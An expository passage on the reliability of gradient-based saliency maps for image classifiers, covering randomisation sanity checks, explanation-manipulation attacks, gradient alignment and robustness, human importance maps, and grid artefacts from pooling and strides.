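In a uniform region, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout the region. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it.

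A single row of pixels can illustrate this. Suppose a random filter computes 0.5 × left − centre + 0.7 × right, and the row is dark (0.2) on the left and bright (1) on the right. Far from the edge, every unit is on and the gradient is 0.5 − 1 + 0.7 = 0.2. The unit centred on the first bright pixel receives 0.1 − 1 + 0.7 = −0.2 and switches off. This changes the gradients at the last dark pixel and the first two bright ones to −0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, so the map marks the edge even though the network is untrained.

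Adebayo and colleagues therefore describe architecture as a prior, because it favours certain representations before any training. They cite earlier work in which untrained convolutional networks provided useful features for classification, and networks fitted to a single image could remove noise from it. A map from an untrained network may reveal these built-in preferences, including the patterns that pooling creates, but nothing about what training has added. The argument for edges is exact only for one layer, and they only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

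The example also shows why the plain gradient can mark edges and still pass the test. The image and the architecture determine where the marks appear, but their values depend on the weights, so another random filter would put different values, often with different signs, at the same edge.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* why guided backpropagation, which discards negative backward signals, tends to reproduce the input. Ignoring bias terms, a ReLU unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with its input. If all the signals reaching the active units are positive, the map is a sum of weight vectors that each point partly in the direction of the image. With many random units, the components perpendicular to the image cancel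 and the image remains.

Suppose four units are on, with weight vectors of equal length at 67.5, 22.5, −22.5 and −67.5 degrees to the image, and they receive the backward signals 1, −1, 1 and −1. The plain gradient adds all four contributions and is at right angles to the image. Guided backpropagation keeps only the first and third, whose sum is 22.5 degrees from the image. The result is recognisable because the method discards the two contributions that would have cancelled the component along the image.

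Zheng and colleagues prove that for a network with one sufficiently wide random layer, the result approaches the image itself. For deeper networks, they prove that a signal already aligned with a layer's activity becomes better aligned further down, assuming the weight vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. Random weights roughly satisfy this assumption, and trained weights satisfy it less well.

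Experiments on VGG-16 fit the account. Maps from a network with random weights resembled the whole photograph, while maps from the trained network kept the outline of a bird but lost the leaves and branches in the background, so training does affect guided backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues also found that deleting most of the weights in the upper layers removed much of the picture, whereas replacing them with random weights did not. The maps are therefore sensitive to some changes in the weights, even though they are insensitive to randomisation.

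### Backward rules that lose the class

Sixt and colleagues proved a related result for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer. One popular rule, called z⁺, divides a unit's share according to the positive contributions it received:

share passed from unit j to input i = (wᵢⱼhᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ (wₖⱼhₖ)⁺

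where hᵢ is the input's activity, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two, and ⁺ replaces negative values with zero. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. The theorem says that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, provided that the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-one matrix sends every input in the same direction. Whatever class we start from, the map has the same pattern and only its overall strength or sign can differ.

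For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its share to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. A "cat" signal starts as (1, 0) and a "dog" signal as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after two they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). After five layers, they differ by only 0.0003 in each entry. The ordinary gradient need not lose the difference between signals in this way, because its matrices can have negative entries.

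The same thing happened in real networks. Sixt and colleagues used the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for one photograph, and the two maps were almost identical. They then compared the maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 ImageNet images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that lose class information and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. It was also very close to 1 for guided backpropagation, which the theorem doesn't cover because its backward pass is not linear. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, was the only modified backward rule they tested that did not converge in this way.

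Some researchers had tried to restore class information with a different rule for the last layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map, but not change the detail within them. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because photographs in the standard datasets usually contain one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

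### Disputes about the randomisation tests

Using images with only one object also affects the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a correct map for MNIST highlights the digit, and that a map from a random network may do the same because there is nothing else in the image. The similarity between the maps could then come from the task rather than from a fault in the method.

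One study used tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one task, each image consisted of two small photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was random and only the relevant one after training, so both methods pass the randomisation test on tasks like this.

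Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They give example pictures but no similarity scores. The pictures show that training can change a guided backpropagation map, but not that the map responds to the class, because training on the pairs taught the network to ignore one photograph altogether.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring as well. SSIM contains the factor

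(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. For two maps of unrelated noise the covariance is about zero, and so is the factor. A method that returned random noise and ignored the network would therefore get an almost perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy in ordinary networks, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

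Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map would be expected to stay similar too.

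Strong activity also tends to survive a random layer. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed the layer, and every unit in the first group is at least five times as active as any in the second. By a theorem in the paper, if the first group raises the next unit's input, the chance that the second raises it more is at most about 6%. Zheng and colleagues doubt that this explains why guided backpropagation changes so little. They sent signals back from only the strongest 10% of active units in a layer, then from only the weakest 10%, and for upper layers the resulting maps were practically the same.

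The tests can also rank methods differently from other measures of quality. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP found regions that mattered to the prediction much better than the plain gradient did, although the plain gradient had ranked above them under randomisation. As with DiffROAR, though, a map that only outlined the main object might also do well on this measure. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

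Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This made gradient maps from the original and randomised networks look more alike, as expected if noise had flattered them, but reduced the largest gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. The other version drops the comparison and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

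(complexity after randomisation − complexity before) / complexity before

where complexity is the entropy of the map's values, sorted into bins.

The second version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient. This reversal is hard to interpret because an already noisy gradient map has little room to become more complex. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests, with 1 as the best possible score. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the complexity version between 0.55 and 0.74. All the explanation methods they examined changed to some degree under randomisation, so they all pass by a yes-or-no standard.

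These objections cast doubt on the rankings, but not on the finding that some maps ignore the class. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for two classes without changing any weights, so the way researchers randomise a network can't explain why the maps were similar. Noise can't explain it either, since it would have made the maps less similar.

Tests from 2026 confirm that the result depends heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) examined a classifier that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

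A high similarity may also come from how a method divides up the image. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches, kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 on VGG-16, although the ranking of their pixels changed greatly. Both methods take the patch outlines from the image, so the outlines stay the same when the network changes. Conversely, a map can resemble the output of an edge detector and still depend on what the network has learned. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested masks of this kind and found that they changed almost completely under randomisation, with an overlap of only 0.042 between the regions selected before and after.

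### Shifting every image by a constant

In the reverse kind of test, the network's behaviour stays the same and the map should too. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant to every image and adjusted the first layer's constant terms to cancel it:

new constant term = b − w · m

where m is the shift, w is a unit's weights and b is its original constant term. The two networks give the same output for every pair of corresponding images. Unlike the common term that the softmax cancels, this change leaves even the logits as they were.

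In the two-pixel network from the first section, subtracting 1 from both pixels turns the image (0.6, 0.5) into (−0.4, −0.5). Changing the constant in the second unit from −1 to +1 restores the logit of 0.3, and the gradient is still (3, −1). But gradient times input changes from (1.8, −0.5) to (−1.2, 0.5), so the attributions of both pixels change sign without any change in the network's decisions.

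Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two networks, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, while gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients gave the same maps with a black baseline, because black shifted along with the images, but not with a baseline of zeros. When they shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps even with the black baseline.

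Shifting the baseline by the same checkerboard would avoid this failure, so it comes from the method's dependence on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of such methods to unstated choices like this one. Guided backpropagation passes this test despite doing so badly on the earlier ones, since a map that barely depends on the network can easily stay stable under harmless changes.

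### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked the map instead of the prediction. They looked for the small change δ that

maximises the difference between the maps of x and x + δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same predicted class

by taking repeated gradient steps. One attack lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third drew importance towards a chosen region. In one photograph, the map for "trailer truck" moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Like Srinivas and Fleuret later, Ghorbani and colleagues used a smooth version of the ReLU to get usable second derivatives. They then applied the altered image to the original network.

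Even random pixel changes had a large effect on the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 in 512 ImageNet photographs. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack deliberately.

The first-order explanation is that

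∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a simple model S = g(w · x), every component of the gradient changes by the fraction (w · δ) g″/g′. If δ moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, so tiny changes can add up to a large one in a big image. In this simple model the attack also changes the score, but in deeper networks the directions that alter the map most and those that alter the score most can differ.

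*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) altered images imperceptibly so that their maps matched an arbitrary target, while all the class probabilities stayed about the same. The paper attributes this to curvature. The gradient is always at right angles to the surface on which the output is constant, so it keeps its direction as we move along a flat surface but turns as we move along a curved one. On a circle of radius r, moving a distance d turns the gradient by d/r radians, so a step of 0.1 turns it by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1 and by less than 6 degrees if the radius is 1. The paper proves a general bound on the change in the map, proportional to the surface's curvature and the distance travelled along it.

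Curvature makes an explanation unstable but not wrong. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the maps differ because this sensitivity differs between them. A method that gave the same map for both might be easier to use, but it would describe local sensitivity less accurately.

A network's behaviour on real images doesn't determine its gradient map, so someone who controls the network can manipulate the map without changing the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function can keep its values on a manifold while its slopes at right angles to the manifold take any value we choose. In the earlier example of f = 3x₁ + 4x₂, with all images on the horizontal axis, we could replace the 4 with 400 without changing any prediction, and the gradient would point almost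 entirely off the manifold. Unlike the softmax shift, this kind of change also alters the gradients of probabilities.

### What a pass establishes

If a change to the weights reverses a network's decisions but leaves the map the same, the map can't be a faithful account of those decisions. In this sense, a faithful map must pass the randomisation test, but only when the change affects how the network responds to the image. Stability under small changes to the image is not necessary in the same way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists randomisation as a test of fidelity, while *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check because of its known shortcomings.

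A map can pass these tests and still mark the wrong part of the image. Suppose we flip every plain gradient map from left to right. The flipped maps change with the weights, the labels and the class, and are unaffected by constant shifts, exactly like the originals, but they put the importance on the wrong side of the image. Unflipped gradients can also mislead. In ordinary networks trained on BlockMNIST, they marked a block that hardly ever affected the predicted class.

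## Do better-looking gradients mean better learned features?

A gradient might indicate what kind of features a network has learned, even if it is an unreliable map of a single decision. "Better" features can mean ones that withstand attacks, keep working on new kinds of data, or are closer to those people use. Readable gradients are closely linked to robustness to attacks, though smoothness may explain much of the link. The evidence linking readable gradients to better generalisation is weak, and how human-like a network appears depends on the measure.

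### Training for aligned gradients

Most studies of robust classifiers never varied alignment on its own. Ganz and colleagues tried to do this by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any altered images. Their loss is

L_class + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇Sₜ(x), g(x, t))]

where L_class is the usual classification loss, Sₜ is the logit of class t, g(x, t) is a target gradient for that class, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The penalty depends only on direction. In the two-pixel network at (0.6, 0.3), the gradient is (2, −2), and a target of (0.3, −0.2) gives a penalty of 0.02. A gradient of (20, −20) would get the same penalty, although the network would be ten times as sensitive.

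Since there is no single correct gradient, Ganz and colleagues tried several kinds of target. The simplest point from the image towards a representative of the class, g = rₜ − x. The representative rₜ is one arbitrary training image, the average of the class, or the class member nearest to x. A more principled target comes from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule,

∇log p(t | x) = ∇log p(x | t) − ∇log p(x)

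so subtracting the score of all images from the score of class t leaves the direction that makes class t more probable. They computed both scores at a medium noise level. With too little noise the two scores are almost identical, and with too much the difference has little to do with the image.

They first tested the nearest-neighbour target on points along a line in a plane. All the targets lie on the same line, so the penalty discourages slopes at right angles to it. The result was a simple case of off-manifold robustness, with 75.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training.

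The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They limit either the total length of the change to the image or the change to each pixel value.

| Training | Unaltered images | Length up to 0.5 | Up to 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
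| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, limited length | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, limited per value | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four targets made the network much more robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Adversarial training still did best against the kind of attack it used. Against changes of length 1, twice the training limit, the diffusion targets reached 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for adversarial training on limited length. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they reached 65.96% under attacks of limited length, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. The comparison is not entirely even, because the diffusion targets rely on a second network trained to model the images.

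Increasing λ made class features more recognisable and the networks more robust. Adding the penalty to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under attacks of limited length from 57.41% to 62.66%. The effect also appeared in networks without convolutions. It was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With diffusion targets, accuracy rose from 2.37% to 25.21% under attacks of limited length, but only from 0.00% to 5.50% under attacks of limited size per value.

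### Could smoothness explain the gain?

Aligned gradients also tend to be smooth. If a logit's gradient pointed exactly towards the same representative from every image, the logit would depend only on the distance to that representative. Its gradient would then change direction slowly as the image changed, unlike an ordinary network's. The penalty could therefore make a network robust by smoothing it, whatever the target looks like.

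The results with a single training image fit this explanation. Directing every gradient for "horse" towards one arbitrary photograph of a horse worked about as well as using the average horse image. The diffusion targets did about eight points better on attacks of limited length, so the content of the target probably matters too.

Ganz and colleagues argue that they penalise the gradient's direction and not its length, and that earlier networks trained for short gradients did not show alignment. But Srinivas and colleagues found aligned gradients after training with a gradient penalty, and a later study found the same in a much larger network. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient. (Transformers process an image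 as patches that exchange information.) This sum matters because, to a first approximation, an attack that changes each value by at most ε can raise the loss by

ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

They also trained a network to align its logit gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising the gradients' length. The last two columns of the table show the correlation across pixels between gradient size and edge strength.

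| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks of 4/255 | Edges and logit gradient | Edges and loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Short gradients | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The penalty on large gradients doesn't specify what the gradient should look like, yet training with it produced image-like gradients and over 90% of the robustness of adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) had already reported that such penalties could compete with adversarial training. Smoothness can evidently produce both robustness and alignment, so finding the two together doesn't show that one causes the other.

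Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the edge-alignment result as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the target was the same for every class, so it contained no information for telling a horse from a dog. In principle, a network could meet the target without becoming more robust. If it added the same large term to every logit, and that term's gradient followed the edges at each training image, all the logit gradients would align with the edges and no prediction would change.

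The correlations suggest that something like this partly happened. Loss gradients don't contain the common term, and the edge-trained network was the only one whose logit gradients matched much better than its loss gradients. But the network became more robust, so training must have changed the classifier itself too. Its gradients were smooth as well as image-like, so smoothness is again a possible cause.

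In another variant, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the absolute value of its gradient with the edges in the image. The training succeeded, but the network did not become robust. Its gradients flipped sign rapidly between neighbouring pixels. Saliency maps usually discard the sign, so a map can match an object's edges even when the network is as easy to attack as before.

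### Moving the map to the right region

Besides making a network more robust, better features may help it work on data that differ from its training set. The results already described are mixed. Ganz and colleagues' penalty lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary test images but raised a vision transformer's from 80.51% to 85.75%. Aggarwal and colleagues' light adversarial training helped on unfamiliar digits, but training on noise helped almost as much.

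A more direct test is to change a misleading cue between training and testing. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks generalise better when training moves their saliency maps to the region that matters. They first used artificial images containing either one or two crosses. In training, a small box in one bottom corner indicated the class, and in testing the box was in the opposite corner. A standard ResNet-18 relied on the box and misclassified the test images. Methods designed to reduce its reliance on the box improved both its saliency maps and its performance.

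They then used two chest X-ray tasks. One was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital datasets. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one dataset, and in testing 90% came from the other. The relevant region was a large circle that left out the edges of the image, where the datasets differed visibly. The other task was to detect pneumonia, with the split similarly reversed between X-rays taken from the front and from the back. The relevant regions were boxes around the signs of disease.

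Viviano and colleagues compared five ways to use these regions:

- **GradMask** penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits outside the region.
- **Right for the Right Reasons** does the same with the gradient of the summed log-probabilities.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal signals for the full image and for a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled.
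- **Adversarial matching** trains a second network to tell those signals apart, and the classifier to prevent it. It is unrelated to adversarial training on attacks.
- **Masked training** uses only the shuffled copies.

The table gives averages over ten training runs with the misleading cue. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap is the area shared by the region and the pixels with the largest gradients, divided by the area the two cover together.

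| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than chance, while ActDiff had the best AUC with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. For the heart, masked training had the highest AUC without improving the map, though its results varied a lot between runs. Without the misleading cue, GradMask still raised the overlap for the heart from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubt that saliency maps can show whether a network has learned the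 wrong features.

The maps were somewhat informative. Ordinary networks trained with the misleading cue had less overlap than those trained without it (0.40 versus 0.48 for the heart, and 0.10 versus 0.17 for pneumonia). However, this difference did not help identify which correction worked.

A likely reason is that a misleading cue can appear in the same place as the relevant features. If two hospitals produce images with different contrast, the lungs differ as well as the edges, so a network that recognises the hospital could still have a map centred on the lungs. Viviano and colleagues also note that a network may learn a pattern inside the relevant region and respond to the same pattern elsewhere. Their datasets were small and the reversals severe, and the study tested where gradients were large, not whether they looked like the class. The results therefore count against using a map's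 position to judge generalisation, but they don't show whether classifiers with class-like gradients generalise better.

### Comparing gradients with human importance maps

People and networks also rely on different parts of an image. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the gradient maps of 84 ImageNet networks with maps from an online game called ClickMe. Players marked the parts of a photograph they considered important, and the game tested whether a network could recognise the object from those parts alone. The game produced maps for almost 200,000 images.

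For each image, Fel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the network's map and the human map. They divided it by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two halves of the players, so a score of 100% means a network agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

The best ordinary network, DenseNet121, scored 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. More accurate networks did worse. A ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy scored 22%, no better than BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Even these scores may be partly due to the tendency of both people and networks to favour the centre of a photograph. As a control, Fel and colleagues used the average human map for every image, and only half of the networks beat it.

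They saw the same decline with Clicktionary, a smaller set of maps from a game between two people, so it was not limited to maps from games played with a network. They suggest that more accurate networks may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports a similar decline using smoothed gradients, but the best match came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps. This supports a link between robustness and human-like maps, although the smoothing may have contributed to the match.

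Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match the human maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds the penalty

λ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(∇S))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖

to the classification loss. Here φ is the human map and Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes. The function z rescales each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and ⁺ keeps only the positive values, so the penalty concentrates on regions that the person or the network ranks as important.

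A vision transformer's ClickMe score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 points. Accuracy also improved for VGG16 and ResNet-50, but hardly at all for EfficientNetB0. So networks can be trained to match human maps without losing accuracy. The higher ClickMe score by itself is weak evidence about the network's features, because the training directly rewarded it.

A separate experiment tested how people and networks use the important regions. 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. Fel and colleagues varied how much of the important region was visible, from 1% to 100%, and measured how quickly accuracy improved as more of it appeared. The harmonised transformer's curve was closer to the human curve than the ordinary transformer's, although it had not been trained on this task. This is better evidence that the features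 changed, but it is not fully independent, because the visible regions came from Clicktionary and the training had already taught the network to favour similar regions.

### Joint energy-based models

Human maps measure only one kind of human likeness. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, compared models with people on six benchmarks while varying how much the models learned about the images themselves. They used joint energy-based models, which deliberately train the image density that Srinivas and Fleuret found implicit in every softmax classifier. The probability of an image and its class splits into two parts:

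log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Ordinary training fits only p(y|x). A joint model also learns p(x), which is proportional to Σᵧ exp(Sᵧ(x)), where Sᵧ(x) is the logit for class y. Training increases this sum for real images and decreases it for images that the model generates by noisy gradient ascent. This constrains the term common to all the logits, which a classification loss leaves free.

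A weight α sets the balance, from 0 for classification alone to 1 for modelling images alone. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model, all with the same type of convolutional network. The best value of α differed between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Comparison with people | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Which distorted patches look most like the original | 0.6 |
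| Gloss | How shiny a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | How labels for an ambiguous image are distributed | 0.8 |
| Altered images | Which images cause mistakes | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape and texture | Which cue decides the class | 0.5–0.6 |
| ClickMe | Which regions matter | 0.3 |

In tests of perceptual similarity, the best joint model was the most accurate at choosing the closer of two patches, but it scored 57.5% on just-noticeable differences, slightly below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4%. On gloss, the best joint model beat both an image-generating model and a classifier from an earlier study. On altered images, joint models' mistakes matched human mistakes more closely when the models combined both kinds of training, but less closely than those of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

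The shape-texture benchmark uses images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, while the best joint models chose it almost 70%. The preference for shape kept increasing with α, so the choice of 0.5–0.6 as the best value apparently also reflects accuracy.

No benchmark favoured α = 0 or α = 1. The disadvantage at α = 1 is partly a result of the training method, because a model trained only on images never learns which output belongs to which class. The improvement over α = 0 is more informative, although most of the benchmarks used only two training runs for each value of α. The best α also varied, which matters for interpreting gradients because the model whose maps best matched the regions people chose was not the one whose uncertainty best matched people's uncertainty.

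The ClickMe maps in this study also differed from ordinary input gradients. The ImageNet models took a compressed code from an autoencoder as input, so Chang Ortega and colleagues calculated the gradient with respect to that code and used the decoder's derivatives to convert it to pixel space. Bordt and colleagues had found that even random maps built from a decoder's derivatives look structured. Because all the models shared a decoder, it affects how the maps look more than it affects the comparison between values of α.

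### Human-like features or an implicit image model

Aligned gradients are arguably a sign of human-like features. If the small changes that affect a network most also make the image look more like the class to a person, the network is sensitive to the same features as the person, at least near that image. To check their networks for alignment, Ganz and colleagues altered images to increase the probability of a class, which a term shared by all the logits cannot affect. The class features that appeared must therefore have come from what the network uses to separate classes. The harmonised transformer's more human-like performance with partly hidden photographs also supports this view.

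The opposing argument is that a classifier doesn't need realistic gradients to tell real images apart. Removing a network's slopes in off-manifold directions, which lead away from real images, can align its gradients with the manifold and make it more robust without changing its class scores for any real image. Score matching made gradients clearer but lowered accuracy. On this view, a readable gradient mainly reflects what the network has learned about images in general and how it behaves away from real ones.

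Results from the joint models suggest that the two explanations are hard to separate. Classification doesn't require learning p(x), but giving it more weight in training made the models classify by shape instead of texture more often. Smoothness may again explain some of this. In a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues, cited by Chang Ortega and colleagues, blurring alone gave an ordinary classifier part of the advantage that generative models have in shape preference and human likeness.

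## How pooling and strides put grid patterns in the gradient

Some of the graininess in a gradient map comes from the layers that shrink the image, regardless of which features the network has learned. A typical convolutional network halves the width and height five times, from 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 positions. Backpropagation goes through these steps in reverse, spreading each gradient value over several positions, and the usual ways of shrinking an image make the spread uneven.

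### Four ways to shrink a 4 by 4 image

A layer's stride is the distance its grid of weights moves between outputs. Suppose a convolution has a 2 by 2 grid of weights, 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. With a stride of 2, its windows divide a 4 by 4 image into four tiles, and each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. If the score is the sum of the four outputs, the gradient in every tile is 1, 1, 1 and −1, whatever the image shows. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, applied the same weights to a 16 by 16 image and got a regular grid. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights once, so all these pixels would have the same derivative, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

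The table compares this layer with three others that also turn each tile into one number. The tile's pixel values are 0.2 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.1 in the bottom row.

| Layer | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 convolution, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 by 1 convolution, stride 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max pooling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pooling | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

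A 1 by 1 convolution with a stride of 2 skips three quarters of its input values, so they get no gradient from it. ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers, as Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) noted in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*. According to *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), these layers sit on both paths through ResNet's downsampling block, so three quarters of the values entering the block have no effect on its output. The image's pixels can still have a gradient, because earlier layers mix neighbouring pixels. The 2018 paper's variant, ResNet-D, averages each 2 by 2 tile before one of these convolutions and sets the convolution's stride to 1.

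With max pooling, the pattern depends on which value in each tile is largest, so it is less regular than the pattern from a stride. It can also change abruptly. If the two largest values in a tile are 0.60 and 0.59, raising the second by 0.02 moves the tile's entire gradient to it. Average pooling gives each of the tile's four pixels a quarter of the gradient both before and after the change.

A stride can produce a grid even if all the weights are equal. When a 3 by 3 window moves two pixels at a time, its positions overlap unevenly, and a pixel away from the border lies in one, two or four windows. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that the overlap is uneven whenever the stride doesn't divide the width of the window. The paper is mainly about image generators, which often enlarge images with the same operation that backpropagation uses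 to pass gradients back through a convolution. Choosing a window width that the stride divides removes the uneven overlap, but unequal weights can still produce a grid, as in the 2 by 2 example.

Successive layers add patterns at different scales. The second layer that halves the map can create a grid that repeats every four pixels in the image, and the third can create one that repeats every eight. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the size of the gradient formed a checkerboard pattern after each strided convolution or pooling layer.

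These grids affect any method that follows the gradient. Odena and colleagues trained image generators against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The discriminator's gradient guides the generator. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had a strong two-pixel pattern, while an ordinary first layer left only very mild traces. They also found that shifting the image slightly at each step of gradient ascent gives cleaner images, because the grids then partly cancel.

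The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding every other value. Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, had already applied it to the VGG network. When they used the network's representation to construct smooth transitions between images, visible artefacts appeared, so they replaced the network's max pooling with a blurred average of squared values.

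### Measuring the grain layer by layer

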